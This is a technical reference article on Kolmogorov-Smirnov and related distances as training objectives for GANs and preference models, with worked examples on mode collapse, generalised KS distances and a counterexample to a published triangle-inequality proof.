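# Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances as training objectives: stability, mode coverage and models of human preference

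## Generative models, mode collapse and the distances used to train them

A generative model trains on real examples of some kind of data, such as images or text, and produces new ones. The real examples are draws from an unknown probability distribution P, the target, and the model's outputs are draws from a distribution Q. Training should bring Q close to P, but there are many ways to measure the distance between two distributions, and a model that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

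Generative models often lose variety, a failure called mode collapse. A model trained on handwritten digits, for example, may produce convincing ones, twos and threes but hardly ever a seven. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, train two neural networks against each other. In *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN*, Falkiewicz, Takeishi and Kalousis (2024) proposed to prevent mode collapse by training a GAN on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, which in one dimension is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. They reported stable training and resistance to mode collapse.

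### The game of generator and critic

The generator is a neural network g that takes noise, a vector z of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and returns a sample g(z), such as an image. These samples follow a distribution Q, which depends on the network's weights.

Sampling from such a network is cheap. Computing the probability of one particular image is not, and this blocks the classical recipe of maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the real data most probable. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, pointed out that Q may not even have a density, because the outputs often fill only a thin surface inside the space of all possible images. (Adding noise to the outputs repairs this on paper, and blurs the pictures.)

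Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, got around the missing density with a second network, the critic c, which they called a discriminator. It receives a sample and returns the probability that the sample is real. The two networks then play the game

$$\min_g \max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log c(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-c(g(z)))].$$

Training alternates between a few updates of the critic's weights, which raise this value, and one update of the generator's weights, which lowers it, using small batches of samples to estimate the averages. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that this is a game rather than an ordinary minimisation because each network's loss depends on weights that only the other network's updates can change. In practice, the loss function that the generator minimises changes at every step.

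For a fixed generator, the best critic is c(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities of P and Q. With this critic, the value of the game is 2·JS(P, Q) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence defined below. This value is lowest when Q equals P, in which case the critic returns one half everywhere.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that early in training, the critic classifies the generator's poor samples as fake with near certainty, so the term log(1 − c(g(z))) flattens and the generator receives almost no gradient. They suggested training the generator to maximise log c(g(z)) instead. This keeps the same fixed point and gives stronger gradients early on, but it also affects the variety of the generator's samples.

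### Stability, coverage and quality

Stability, coverage and quality are separate properties, though people often conflate them when they say that a GAN "works" or "fails". Training is stable if it settles instead of oscillating or diverging. A mode is a region where the target distribution P concentrates probability, such as one digit class, and coverage is good if the generator's distribution Q gives each mode about the same share of probability as P does. Quality is how well a single output would pass for a real one. A generator that always returns the same flawless image of a seven has perfect quality but very poor coverage, and its training curves may still look stable.

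Mode dropping means that Q gives a mode of the target almost no probability. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Goodfellow and colleagues called collapse "the Helvetica scenario" in their first paper, where they described how a generator trained too long without updating the critic maps many values of z to the same x. This happens because, as Arjovsky and colleagues noted, the optimal generator against a frozen critic puts all its probability on the points with the highest scores.

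Stable training does not guarantee mode coverage, as an experiment in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) shows. It used Stacked MNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally likely modes that a classifier can count. With the classic GAN loss and penalties on the critic's slope at both real and generated samples, training was stable, but the generator covered only 693 modes. With the same penalties and a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one, it covered all 1,000. When the penalty applied only at real samples, training diverged under either loss. The network was small and the dataset artificial, but one counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee.

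### The standard distances

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and it comes in two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx.$$

The direction of the KL divergence strongly affects the variety of generated samples. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, observed that KL(P‖Q), which maximum likelihood training minimizes, grows without limit where the data distribution P has mass and the model distribution Q has almost none. It therefore penalizes missing modes very heavily and fake-looking samples very little. The reverse direction, KL(Q‖P), does the opposite.

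Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) showed this difference in *f-GAN* by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians, which it cannot match exactly. The best fit had a standard deviation of 1.83 under KL(P‖Q) and 1.63 under KL(Q‖P), so the KL(P‖Q) fit is wider and covers more of the target. They also showed how to train a GAN on any f-divergence. These divergences are defined using the density ratio and include both directions of KL.

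The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M).$$

It is symmetric, never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), and is what the original GAN minimises when its critic is optimal. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event A at all:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

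To see how these measures change when a mode is missing, suppose P contains ten equally likely and clearly distinct digits, and Q reproduces nine of them perfectly but omits the tenth. Then KL(P‖Q) is infinite, total variation is 0.1, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.105, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.036, a twentieth of its maximum. Minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence requires restoring the tenth digit, but doing so lowers the objective only slightly.

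The alternative generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended is worse in this respect. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, with an optimal critic, its gradient equals the gradient of KL(Q‖P) − 2·JS(P, Q). This direction of the KL divergence penalizes a dropped mode only slightly, and the Jensen-Shannon term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. They offered this as an explanation of why GANs produce good-looking samples but drop many modes.

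All the measures so far share another weakness: they ignore how far apart the samples lie. The Wasserstein-1 distance (also called the earth mover's distance) is the lowest cost of moving the probability mass of P until it forms Q, where cost is mass times distance:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

Here γ ranges over the transport plans, the joint distributions with P and Q as their marginals. Arjovsky and colleagues compared the measures with P uniform on one line segment and Q uniform on a parallel segment a distance θ away. For every nonzero θ, total variation is 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite. The Wasserstein-1 distance is |θ|, so it is the only one with a gradient that can bring the segments together. Gradients also shrink in real networks. When Arjovsky and Bottou froze a partly trained generator and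 trained a new critic against it, the generator's gradient fell by orders of magnitude within 4,000 critic updates.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities within and between the two distributions. The similarity comes from a kernel k, for instance the Gaussian kernel, which is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y'),$$

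with x, x′ drawn from P and y, y′ from Q. The method in *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015) trains a generator on this quantity directly, with no critic network. Li, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *MMD GAN*, found that a fixed kernel needed large batches and lagged behind GANs on harder image sets, so they put a critic back in to learn the kernel.

Several of these distances are instances of one formula. An integral probability metric fixes a class F of test functions and takes the largest difference in their averages:

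$$d_F(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in F}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[f(x)].$$

A GAN critic fits this role because training adjusts it to score real and generated samples as differently as possible. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) sorts the main GAN variants by their test functions, and *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) places the KS distance in the same family.

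| Test functions | Distance | GAN variant |
|---|---|---|
| All functions with values between 0 and 1 | Total variation | Energy-based GAN |
| Functions with slope at most 1 | Wasserstein-1 | Wasserstein GAN |
| Functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space | MMD | Moment matching network, MMD GAN |
| Step functions that are 1 up to a threshold and 0 beyond it | KS distance | Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN, in a multivariate form |

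### Learned models of preference

Many tasks have no collection of ideal outputs to imitate, so developers use human judgement instead. The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then tune the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In this setting the generator is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt.

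The reward model, one kind of preference model, usually rests on a formula by Bradley and Terry. People see two outputs i and j and choose one. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Fitting the network means choosing weights that maximise the probability of the recorded choices, or equivalently minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If 80 per cent of the choices favour output A over output B, the fitted difference between their scores is log 4, or about 1.39. Adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the difference. If the tuning step then maximises only the average score, and A and B are the only options, the best policy always returns A, even though 20 per cent of the choices favoured B.

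The worry about missing modes therefore applies to bodies of opinion as it did to digit classes. Does a small KS distance rule out missing modes, and how much of that assurance remains when a neural network estimates the distance from samples? Does that assurance still hold when P is a judgement distribution (the shares of a population that would give each possible answer) and someone then optimises a policy against the preference model fitted to those answers?

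### Three kinds of guarantee

Mathematical results about training objectives cover different things, and much confusion about GANs comes from mistaking one kind of result for another.

Some guarantees apply at the minimum of the objective, where Q must equal P. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for the original GAN. Their convergence argument assumes unlimited capacity, an optimal critic at every step, and direct changes to Q. Real training changes a network's weights instead, and they conceded that the guarantee does not cover neural networks. MMD has the same property for suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian.

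A second kind concerns finite samples. Nobody has P itself, only m examples from it, and an estimated distance carries noise; Li and colleagues remind their readers that the sample estimate of MMD may differ from zero even when P and Q are identical. The claim by Falkiewicz and colleagues that minimising the KS distance avoids mode dropping comes with a condition of this sort, "a sufficient sampling budget". Zhang and colleagues gave a bound for critics from a limited class of neural networks. With high probability, the trained model Q_m satisfies

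$$d(P,Q_m)\;\le\;\inf_{Q}d(P,Q)+\frac{C}{\sqrt m}+\varepsilon.$$

The three terms are the error of the best generator available, the error from having only m examples, and how far training fell short of the optimum. The distance d on the left is the one the limited critics can measure, and it may be much weaker than the distance in the theory. When Zhang and colleagues translated their bound into a stronger standard distance, the sampling error shrank only as m^(−1/(d+3)), where d is now the dimension of the data. In ten dimensions, halving that error takes about 8,000 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for the weaker distance.

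The bound takes ε as given. Showing that gradient training reaches a small ε requires the third kind of guarantee, which is the hardest to obtain. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training a Wasserstein critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, but their algorithm only approximates that critic. It limits the critic's slope by clamping its weights to a small range, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do so. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced the clamp with a gradient penalty. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of the theory, controlling the slope still does not make the problem convex, remove mode collapse or ensure that the network has found the exact critic.

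The relativistic loss on Stacked MNIST is a clearer example. Earlier work had proved that its landscape has no local minima corresponding to dropped modes, and that a path leads from any starting point to the optimum without the loss increasing. But Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on this loss can still fail to converge if the critic's slope is not penalized.

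## The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance in one and many dimensions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance goes back to work by Kolmogorov in 1933 and Smirnov in 1948. Statisticians use it to test whether a sample came from a given distribution, or whether two samples came from the same one. Every distribution on the real line has a cumulative distribution function (CDF), F_P(x) = P(X ≤ x), which gives the share of its mass at or below x. The distance is the largest gap between two of these functions:

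$$\mathrm{KS}(P,Q)=\sup_x |F_P(x)-F_Q(x)|.$$

Suppose P and Q are two distributions of star ratings:

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share under P | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Share under Q | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| F_P | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 |
| F_Q | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |

The KS distance is 0.25, because 60 per cent of P's ratings are four stars or fewer, against 85 per cent of Q's. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities P and Q give to any set of ratings. It is 0.45 here, because 70 per cent of P's ratings are either one or five stars, against 25 per cent of Q's. The KS distance is the largest gap over sets of the form "x stars or fewer" only, so it can never exceed total variation.

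The KS distance depends only on the order of the values, not on their spacing. If P puts all its mass at 0 and Q puts all its mass at θ, their KS distance is 1 for every nonzero θ, however small. Total variation has the same weakness, as the example of the parallel line segments showed.

A second formula for the same distance uses quantiles. The quantile function F_Q⁻¹(α) returns the point below which a share α of Q lies. If F_Q is continuous, then

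$$\mathrm{KS}(P,Q)=\sup_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\left|F_P\big(F_Q^{-1}(\alpha)\big)-\alpha\right|.$$

We take the interval that holds the lowest fraction α of Q's mass and measure how much of P's mass lies in it. For example, suppose P and Q are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1 respectively. The lowest 31 per cent of Q lies below 0.5, and so does 69 per cent of P. No other point gives a larger gap, so the distance is about 0.38.

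The function that equals 1 up to t and 0 after it has average F_P(t) under P, so the distance is also an integral probability metric over these threshold functions. *Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks* (Paik, Celentano and colleagues, 2023) starts from a larger class that gives the same value: all functions whose total rise and fall is at most 1. Apart from an added constant, any such function is a weighted mixture of steps up and down, with weights that sum to at most 1, so it cannot separate P from Q better than the best step in it.

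### Why many dimensions are hard

The CDF depends on an order, and points in the plane have no single natural order. The point (1, 3) is smaller than (2, 1) in the first coordinate and larger in the second. The usual two-dimensional CDF gives the mass below and to the left of each point, but the mass above and to the left would be just as valid a choice. On the line, such a choice doesn't change the size of the gap between P and Q, because the mass above x is one minus the mass below it.

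In the plane, the distance can depend on the corner from which the CDFs are accumulated. Suppose P and Q are distributions on the four corners of a square. P gives 0.1 to the top left corner and 0.3 to each of the others, while Q gives 0.4 to the top left corner and 0.2 to each of the others. Their CDFs differ by at most 0.2 when accumulated from the bottom left, but by as much as 0.3 when accumulated from the top left.

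A CDF in d dimensions accumulates mass in a chosen direction along each coordinate, so there are 2^d possible CDFs. The 2^d regions that meet at a point together hold all the mass, so any one CDF can be computed from the others, and only 2^d − 1 are independent. Peacock (1983), who needed a two-dimensional test for astronomical data, proposed taking the largest gap over all the CDFs. *Marginal likelihoods of distances and extinctions to stars* (2014) applies his rule in three dimensions, using all eight CDFs.

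For n data points in the plane, Peacock's test places a corner at every combination of an observed x-coordinate and an observed y-coordinate, and so compares 4n² quadrants. Fasano and Franceschini (1987) placed corners only at the data points themselves, which reduces the number of quadrants to 4n. For 1,000 points, that is 4,000 quadrants instead of 4 million. According to *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2025), this shortcut became the default largely because popular software included it, and its results in experiments were similar to those of the full search.

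Neither version suits images. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 coordinates, so there are 2^784 quadrants around each point, which is more than 10^236. Quadrants also depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the data can change the distance.

### Highest-density regions

*Concentration and Goodness-of-Fit in Higher Dimensions* (Polonik, 1999) removes the need for an order. The quantile formula uses the order of the line only to pick the intervals that hold the lowest α of Q's mass. Any family of regions C(α) can replace these intervals if the regions are nested and Q gives each C(α) mass exactly α. Such families exist in any number of dimensions.

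Polonik chose the smallest regions that hold the required mass. For a collection 𝒞 of allowed sets, the generalised quantile of Q at level α is

$$C_Q(\alpha)\in\arg\min_{C\in\mathcal C}\{\mathrm{vol}(C): Q(C)\ge\alpha\}.$$

If 𝒞 allows every set, these are the highest-density regions of Q, the sets on which its density q is at least some level λ:

$$\Gamma_q(\lambda)=\{x: q(x)\ge\lambda\}.$$

To see why, let λ be fixed and write Q(C) − λ·vol(C) as the integral of q(x) − λ over C. This integral is largest when C contains the points where q exceeds λ and leaves out those where q is below it. A set with the same mass but smaller volume would give a larger value, so no such set exists.

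For a standard normal distribution, the smallest region that holds 68 per cent of the mass is the interval from −1 to 1. For a density with two peaks, the region at a high λ has two disconnected parts, which grow and may merge as λ falls. Because the regions follow the modes of the distribution, they are appealing when mode collapse is a concern.

On the line, the quantile formula uses the regions of just one distribution, but doing the same with highest-density regions can miss a difference between the two distributions, as a simple example from Polonik shows. Let P be a standard normal distribution and Q the half-normal, which is the distribution of the absolute value of a draw from P. The highest-density regions of P are the intervals [−a, a]. P and Q give each of these intervals the same mass, because a number lies in [−a, a] exactly when its absolute value does. The largest gap over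 P's regions is therefore zero, although Q never produces a negative number. If P is the target and Q the model, checking only the target's regions would not reveal that the model leaves out half the target.

The regions of Q expose the difference. They are the intervals [0, a], and P gives each of them half the mass that Q does, so the gap approaches 0.5 as a grows. This is why the definition uses the regions of both distributions. Where 𝒞 allows every set, the generalised KS distance is

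$$\mathrm{GKS}(P,Q)=\sup_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max\Big\{\big|P(\Gamma_p(\lambda))-Q(\Gamma_p(\lambda))\big|,\;\big|P(\Gamma_q(\lambda))-Q(\Gamma_q(\lambda))\big|\Big\}.$$

Falkiewicz and colleagues train their network on this form. Polonik's test statistic adds the two gaps at each level instead of taking the larger one, which at most doubles the value. Despite its name, the generalised distance does not reduce to the ordinary one in one dimension. For the two normal distributions with means 0 and 1, the ordinary distance is 0.38 and the generalised distance is about 0.21, because the generalised distance compares intervals centred on either mean instead of half-lines.

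Polonik proved that P and Q are equal if they agree on all highest-density regions of both. When the densities are bounded, there is a short argument. A density is the stack of its own regions: p(x) is the total length of the levels λ for which x belongs to Γ_p(λ). Integrating over that stack gives

$$\int p^2\,dx=\int_0^\infty P(\Gamma_p(\lambda))\,d\lambda=\int_0^\infty Q(\Gamma_p(\lambda))\,d\lambda=\int pq\,dx.$$

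The middle step uses the agreement on P's regions. Agreement on Q's regions gives ∫q² = ∫pq in the same way. Together the two equations give ∫(p − q)² = 0, so the densities are equal almost everywhere. In the half-normal example, only one of the two equations holds.

The result requires 𝒞 to contain the highest-density regions of both distributions, which Falkiewicz and colleagues describe as "almost equivalent to learning the target distribution". Letting 𝒞 contain every set does not work when only samples are available. The smallest region that holds a whole sample is then the finite set of sample points, which has no volume, so any continuous distribution gives it zero mass. The distance between a continuous distribution and its own sample would therefore always be 1.

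𝒞 must therefore be limited, and the limit determines what the distance can detect. If 𝒞 contains only balls around the origin, the distance compares how far P and Q spread from the origin, and it is zero whenever Q is a rotated copy of P. Polonik also considered convex sets, which suit densities with a single peak but cannot fit two separate peaks. In *Learning High-Density Regions for a Generalized Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test in High-Dimensional Data* (2012), Glazer, Lindenbaoum and Markovitch learned nested regions at nine levels of α directly from the data, without estimating a density first, and used them to detect changes in data streams with 123 features on average. Falkiewicz and colleagues use a neural network to represent the regions.

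### The triangle inequality fails

Falkiewicz and colleagues state that the generalised KS distance is a metric. A metric is symmetric, is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that for any distributions P, Q and H, the distance from P to Q is at most the distance from P to H plus the distance from H to Q. They also call it a pseudo-metric when the regions are imperfect. A pseudo-metric can be zero for unequal distributions but must still satisfy the triangle inequality. Polonik presented his quantity as a test statistic and did not claim it was a metric.

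A small calculation, made for this reference, shows that the triangle inequality fails. Divide a space into four cells of equal volume, and spread each distribution evenly within each cell:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Highest-density regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.04 | {1}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} |
| H | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} |
| Q | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} |

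The regions come from adding cells in order of density. The whole space is also a region, but every distribution gives it a mass of 1. The gaps in mass are:

| Region | P and Q | P and H | H and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 0.14 | 0.12 | not compared |
| {1,2,3} | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Generalised KS distance | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The distance from P to Q is 0.14, but the distances from P to H and from H to Q sum to only 0.13. H and Q differ by 0.02 on cells 1 and 3 together, but the distance between them doesn't include this difference because the pair is not a highest-density region of either distribution. The pair is included only when one of the two distributions being compared is P, which ranks cell 3 above cell 2.

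Spreading probability evenly within each cell makes the smallest regions ambiguous, because every part of a cell is equally dense. Giving each density a very slight slope inside every cell removes these ties. A small enough slope changes the three distances arbitrarily little, so the violation of 0.01 remains.

The published proof, in the appendix on the triangle inequality, has an error in its first step. It starts from the sum of the distances from P to H and from H to Q, and extends each supremum to include the highest-density regions of the third distribution. It assumes that this leaves the sum unchanged because the largest gap between two distributions always occurs on a highest-density region of one of them. But the largest gap occurs on the set where one density exceeds the other, which in general is not a highest-density region of either. In the example, adding {1,3} raises the distance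 between H and Q from 0.01 to 0.02.

The inequality does hold once the class of regions is fixed in advance and every pair of distributions is compared on all of it. For any single region A,

$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\le |P(A)-H(A)|+|H(A)-Q(A)|,$$

and taking the supremum over the same regions on both sides preserves this. With the four regions in the table as the fixed class, the distances are 0.14, 0.12 and 0.02, and the inequality holds exactly. It is not enough to fix the collection 𝒞 and then let each pair of distributions select its own smallest regions from it, since that is what happens in the counterexample. For the same reason, the generalised distance is not a true integral probability metric, although Falkiewicz and colleagues describe it as one: its test functions change with the distributions.

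Polonik's result still holds, so a distance of zero means that P and Q are equal, provided that 𝒞 contains the right regions. However, errors can no longer be added up. Training compares the model with a sample. If the model is close to the sample and the sample is close to the target, we would like to conclude that the model is close to the target, but that conclusion relies on the triangle inequality.

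### Halfspaces and the energy distance

A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary: a line in the plane, a plane in three dimensions. The class of all halfspaces is fixed, and it gives another multivariate KS distance:

$$\mathrm{HS}(P,Q)=\sup_{v,\,b}\;\big|P(v\cdot x\ge b)-Q(v\cdot x\ge b)\big|.$$

The vector v sets the orientation of the boundary and b sets its position. On the real line the halfspaces are half-lines, so this is the ordinary KS distance. In many dimensions it is the largest ordinary KS distance that can be obtained by projecting both distributions onto the same line. Rotating the data does not change this distance.

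The halfspace distance is a metric. It satisfies the triangle inequality because the class of halfspaces is the same for every pair of distributions. If the distance is zero, P and Q have the same projection onto every line, and those projections together determine a distribution, so P = Q.

Gerber, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Density estimation using the perceptron*, call it the perceptron discrepancy, after the early neural network that classifies points by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. Their theory makes use of the triangle inequality. Let P_n be a sample from P, and let Q be the candidate closest to that sample. If P is itself among the candidates, then

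$$\mathrm{HS}(Q,P)\le \mathrm{HS}(Q,P_n)+\mathrm{HS}(P_n,P)\le 2\,\mathrm{HS}(P_n,P).$$

The last step holds because Q is at least as close to the sample as P is. This argument does not work for the generalised KS distance.

The drawback is that the best halfspace is hard to find. Evaluating a given halfspace only requires counting the real and generated samples on each side, but n points in d dimensions allow on the order of n^d different splits, and the search is neither convex nor differentiable. As Gerber and colleagues point out, no algorithm can find the best halfspace in time polynomial in d unless P = NP. Even finding one close to the best is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

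They avoid the search by averaging over all halfspaces instead of looking for the worst one. The average version adds up the squared gap over every direction v of length 1 and every position b:

$$d_H^2(P,Q)=\int_{\|v\|=1}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(P(v\cdot x\ge b)-Q(v\cdot x\ge b)\big)^2\,db\,dv.$$

Gerber and colleagues found that this is, up to a constant that depends only on the dimension, the energy distance, which statisticians already knew:

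$$\mathcal E^2(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb E\|X-Y\|-\mathbb E\|X-X'\|-\mathbb E\|Y-Y'\|,$$

with X and X′ drawn from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. It measures how much farther apart the samples are across the two distributions than within each of them.

The link is easiest to see in one dimension, where |x − y| is the length of the set of points b that separate x from y. Its average over random pairs is therefore the integral over b of the probability that b separates them. If u is the mass of P above b and w the mass of Q above b, this probability is u + w − 2uw for one draw from each, 2u − 2u² for two draws from P, and 2w − 2w² for two from Q. Substituting these into the formula gives the integrand 2(u − w)², twice the squared gap between the CDFs at b. In more dimensions, the same calculation applies along every direction, and the average length of the projection of x − y is proportional to ‖x − y‖.

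For the star ratings above, the squared gaps sum to 0.1225, so the squared energy distance is 0.245. Unlike the KS distance, the squared energy distance depends on the spacing of the values. If the stars counted as 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points, it would be ten times as large.

Computing the energy distance between n real and m generated samples takes O(n² + m²) steps, and the distance has useful gradients, so a generator can train on it without a critic. It is an MMD with the kernel k(x, y) = ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖.

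Averaging over directions weakens the signal when P and Q differ in only a few of them. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions in 100 dimensions, identical except for a small shift in the mean of one coordinate. The halfspace distance equals the one-dimensional distance along that coordinate. A random direction is usually almost at right angles to the shift, so the average squared gap is about a hundredth of the squared gap along the shifted coordinate.

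### The Radon-KS distance

Paik and colleagues derived the halfspace distance differently and extended it. They started with the class of one-dimensional functions whose total rise and fall is at most 1, and looked for its counterpart in many dimensions. They used the Radon transform, which replaces a function with its integrals over all flat boundaries w·x = b. For each direction w, this gives a function of b alone. Radon total variation is the roughness of these functions after filtering, summed over all directions. In one dimension, it equals the ordinary total rise and fall.

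The Radon-KS distance is the integral probability metric over functions whose Radon total variation is at most 1, with a condition at the origin that keeps the value finite. It comes in degrees k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, depending on which derivatives enter the measure of roughness. Paik and colleagues proved that it equals

$$\mathrm{RKS}_k(P,Q)=\sup_{\|w\|=1,\;b\ge 0}\;\Big|\mathbb E_{x\sim P}(w\cdot x-b)_+^k-\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}(w\cdot x-b)_+^k\Big|,$$

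where t₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. For k = 0, the bracket stands for a step, equal to 1 where w·x is at least b and 0 elsewhere.

The function inside the averages is a single neuron, with a weighted sum of the inputs, a threshold b and a simple nonlinearity. When k = 1, it is the rectified linear unit used in many modern networks. One neuron is enough, as one step was on the line, because every function in the class is a weighted mixture of neurons with total weight at most 1, and a mixture cannot separate P from Q better than its best member.

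At degree 0 the neurons are halfspaces, and the Radon-KS distance is the halfspace distance. Requiring b to be non-negative doesn't change this distance, because a halfspace and its complement give the same gap. Higher degrees put more weight on the tails. Suppose Q has all its mass at 0, and P has 99 per cent of its mass at 0 and 1 per cent at a point t. The KS distance is 0.01 wherever t is, but the degree-1 distance is 0.01 times t, so it is 1 if t is 100. This helps with rare extreme values, but the distance can now exceed 1 and changes with the units of the data. At every degree, the Radon-KS distance is zero only when P and Q are equal, provided that the averages in the formula are finite.

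For most integral probability metrics, a neural critic can only approximate the best test function. Here the network can represent it exactly, but training may not find it, because the search over w and b is not convex and Paik and colleagues offer no guarantee that gradient descent reaches the optimum. For degrees 1 and above, they trained ten neurons at once, which made the search more stable, and kept the best of three random starts. At degree 0, the neuron is a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so they fitted a logistic regression to tell the two samples apart and used its boundary to define the halfspace.

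An imperfect search always gives a value that is too low. This has little effect on the false alarm rate of the statistical test used by Paik and colleagues, who shuffle the two samples together many times and run the same imperfect search on each shuffle. The real value is therefore compared with values that have the same flaw. Training a generator on the distance has no such safeguard. If the critic misses the worst direction, the loss is small and training does little to correct the generator.

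### Smoothing the threshold

The zero gradient of a step is a problem for every KS distance in training. *Robust Estimation for Nonparametric Families via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2022) replaces the step with a smooth curve. The paper is about robust estimation, which aims to recover a property of a distribution, such as its mean, after an adversary has corrupted a small share of the data. A KS distance suits this purpose because it never exceeds total variation, so corrupting 1 per cent of the mass can change it by at most 0.01.

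They start from thresholds on a class 𝓕 of functions f, which gives the halfspace distance when the functions are linear. Their smoothed distance is

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F,\;t}\;\big|\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,T(f(x)+t)-\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\,T(f(x)+t)\big|,$$

where T rises gradually from 0 to 1, for example the sigmoid σ from the Bradley-Terry formula. Any such T is the CDF of some random variable Z. The smoothed distance is therefore the ordinary KS distance between the two distributions of f(x) after independent noise, distributed as −Z, has blurred both of them. If Z is always zero, there is no blur and the step returns.

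For the point masses at 0 and θ, the ordinary KS distance stays at 1 as the points move closer, so it gives a generator no gradient to follow. With a sigmoid and f(x) = x, the largest gap occurs halfway between the points and equals tanh(θ/4) for positive θ. This is 0.025 when θ is 0.1, and 0.99 when θ is 10. The distance therefore falls steadily to zero as the points approach each other, but it is almost flat when they are far apart, with a slope below 0.0001 at θ = 20.

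Blurring also makes small differences harder to detect, and the amount of blur depends on the scale of f. If the critic could multiply f by any constant, it could make the sigmoid arbitrarily steep, which would bring back the step and its useless gradient. For estimating a mean, Zhu and colleagues prevent this by using only linear functions f(x) = v·x in which v has length at most 1. This limits the critic's slope, much as a Wasserstein GAN does.

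## What a small distance guarantees about missing modes

If a model leaves out a mode of the target, the two distributions differ on that mode, but a distance reflects the omission only if it compares them on suitable sets. On the real line, suppose a mode occupies the interval from a to b. Its mass is the difference between two values of the CDF, so

$$P((a,b])-Q((a,b])=\big[F_P(b)-F_Q(b)\big]-\big[F_P(a)-F_Q(a)\big].$$

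The KS distance D is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions (CDFs) of P and Q. An interval's mass is the difference between the CDF's values at its two ends, so P and Q differ by at most 2D in the mass they give any interval. If Q gives no probability to a mode that has mass μ under P, then D is at least μ/2. If the mode lies at one end of the distribution, the two CDFs agree at that end and D is at least μ. A KS distance of 0.01 therefore guarantees that Q has not dropped any interval with more than 2 per cent of P's mass.

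This guarantee applies to each mode separately, so a small distance doesn't rule out many missing modes. Suppose P consists of 1,000 equally likely points on a line, and Q doubles the probability of every odd-numbered point and drops every even-numbered one. Q is missing half the modes and the total variation distance is 0.5, but the KS distance is only 0.001 because the surplus on each odd-numbered point cancels the shortfall on the next point.

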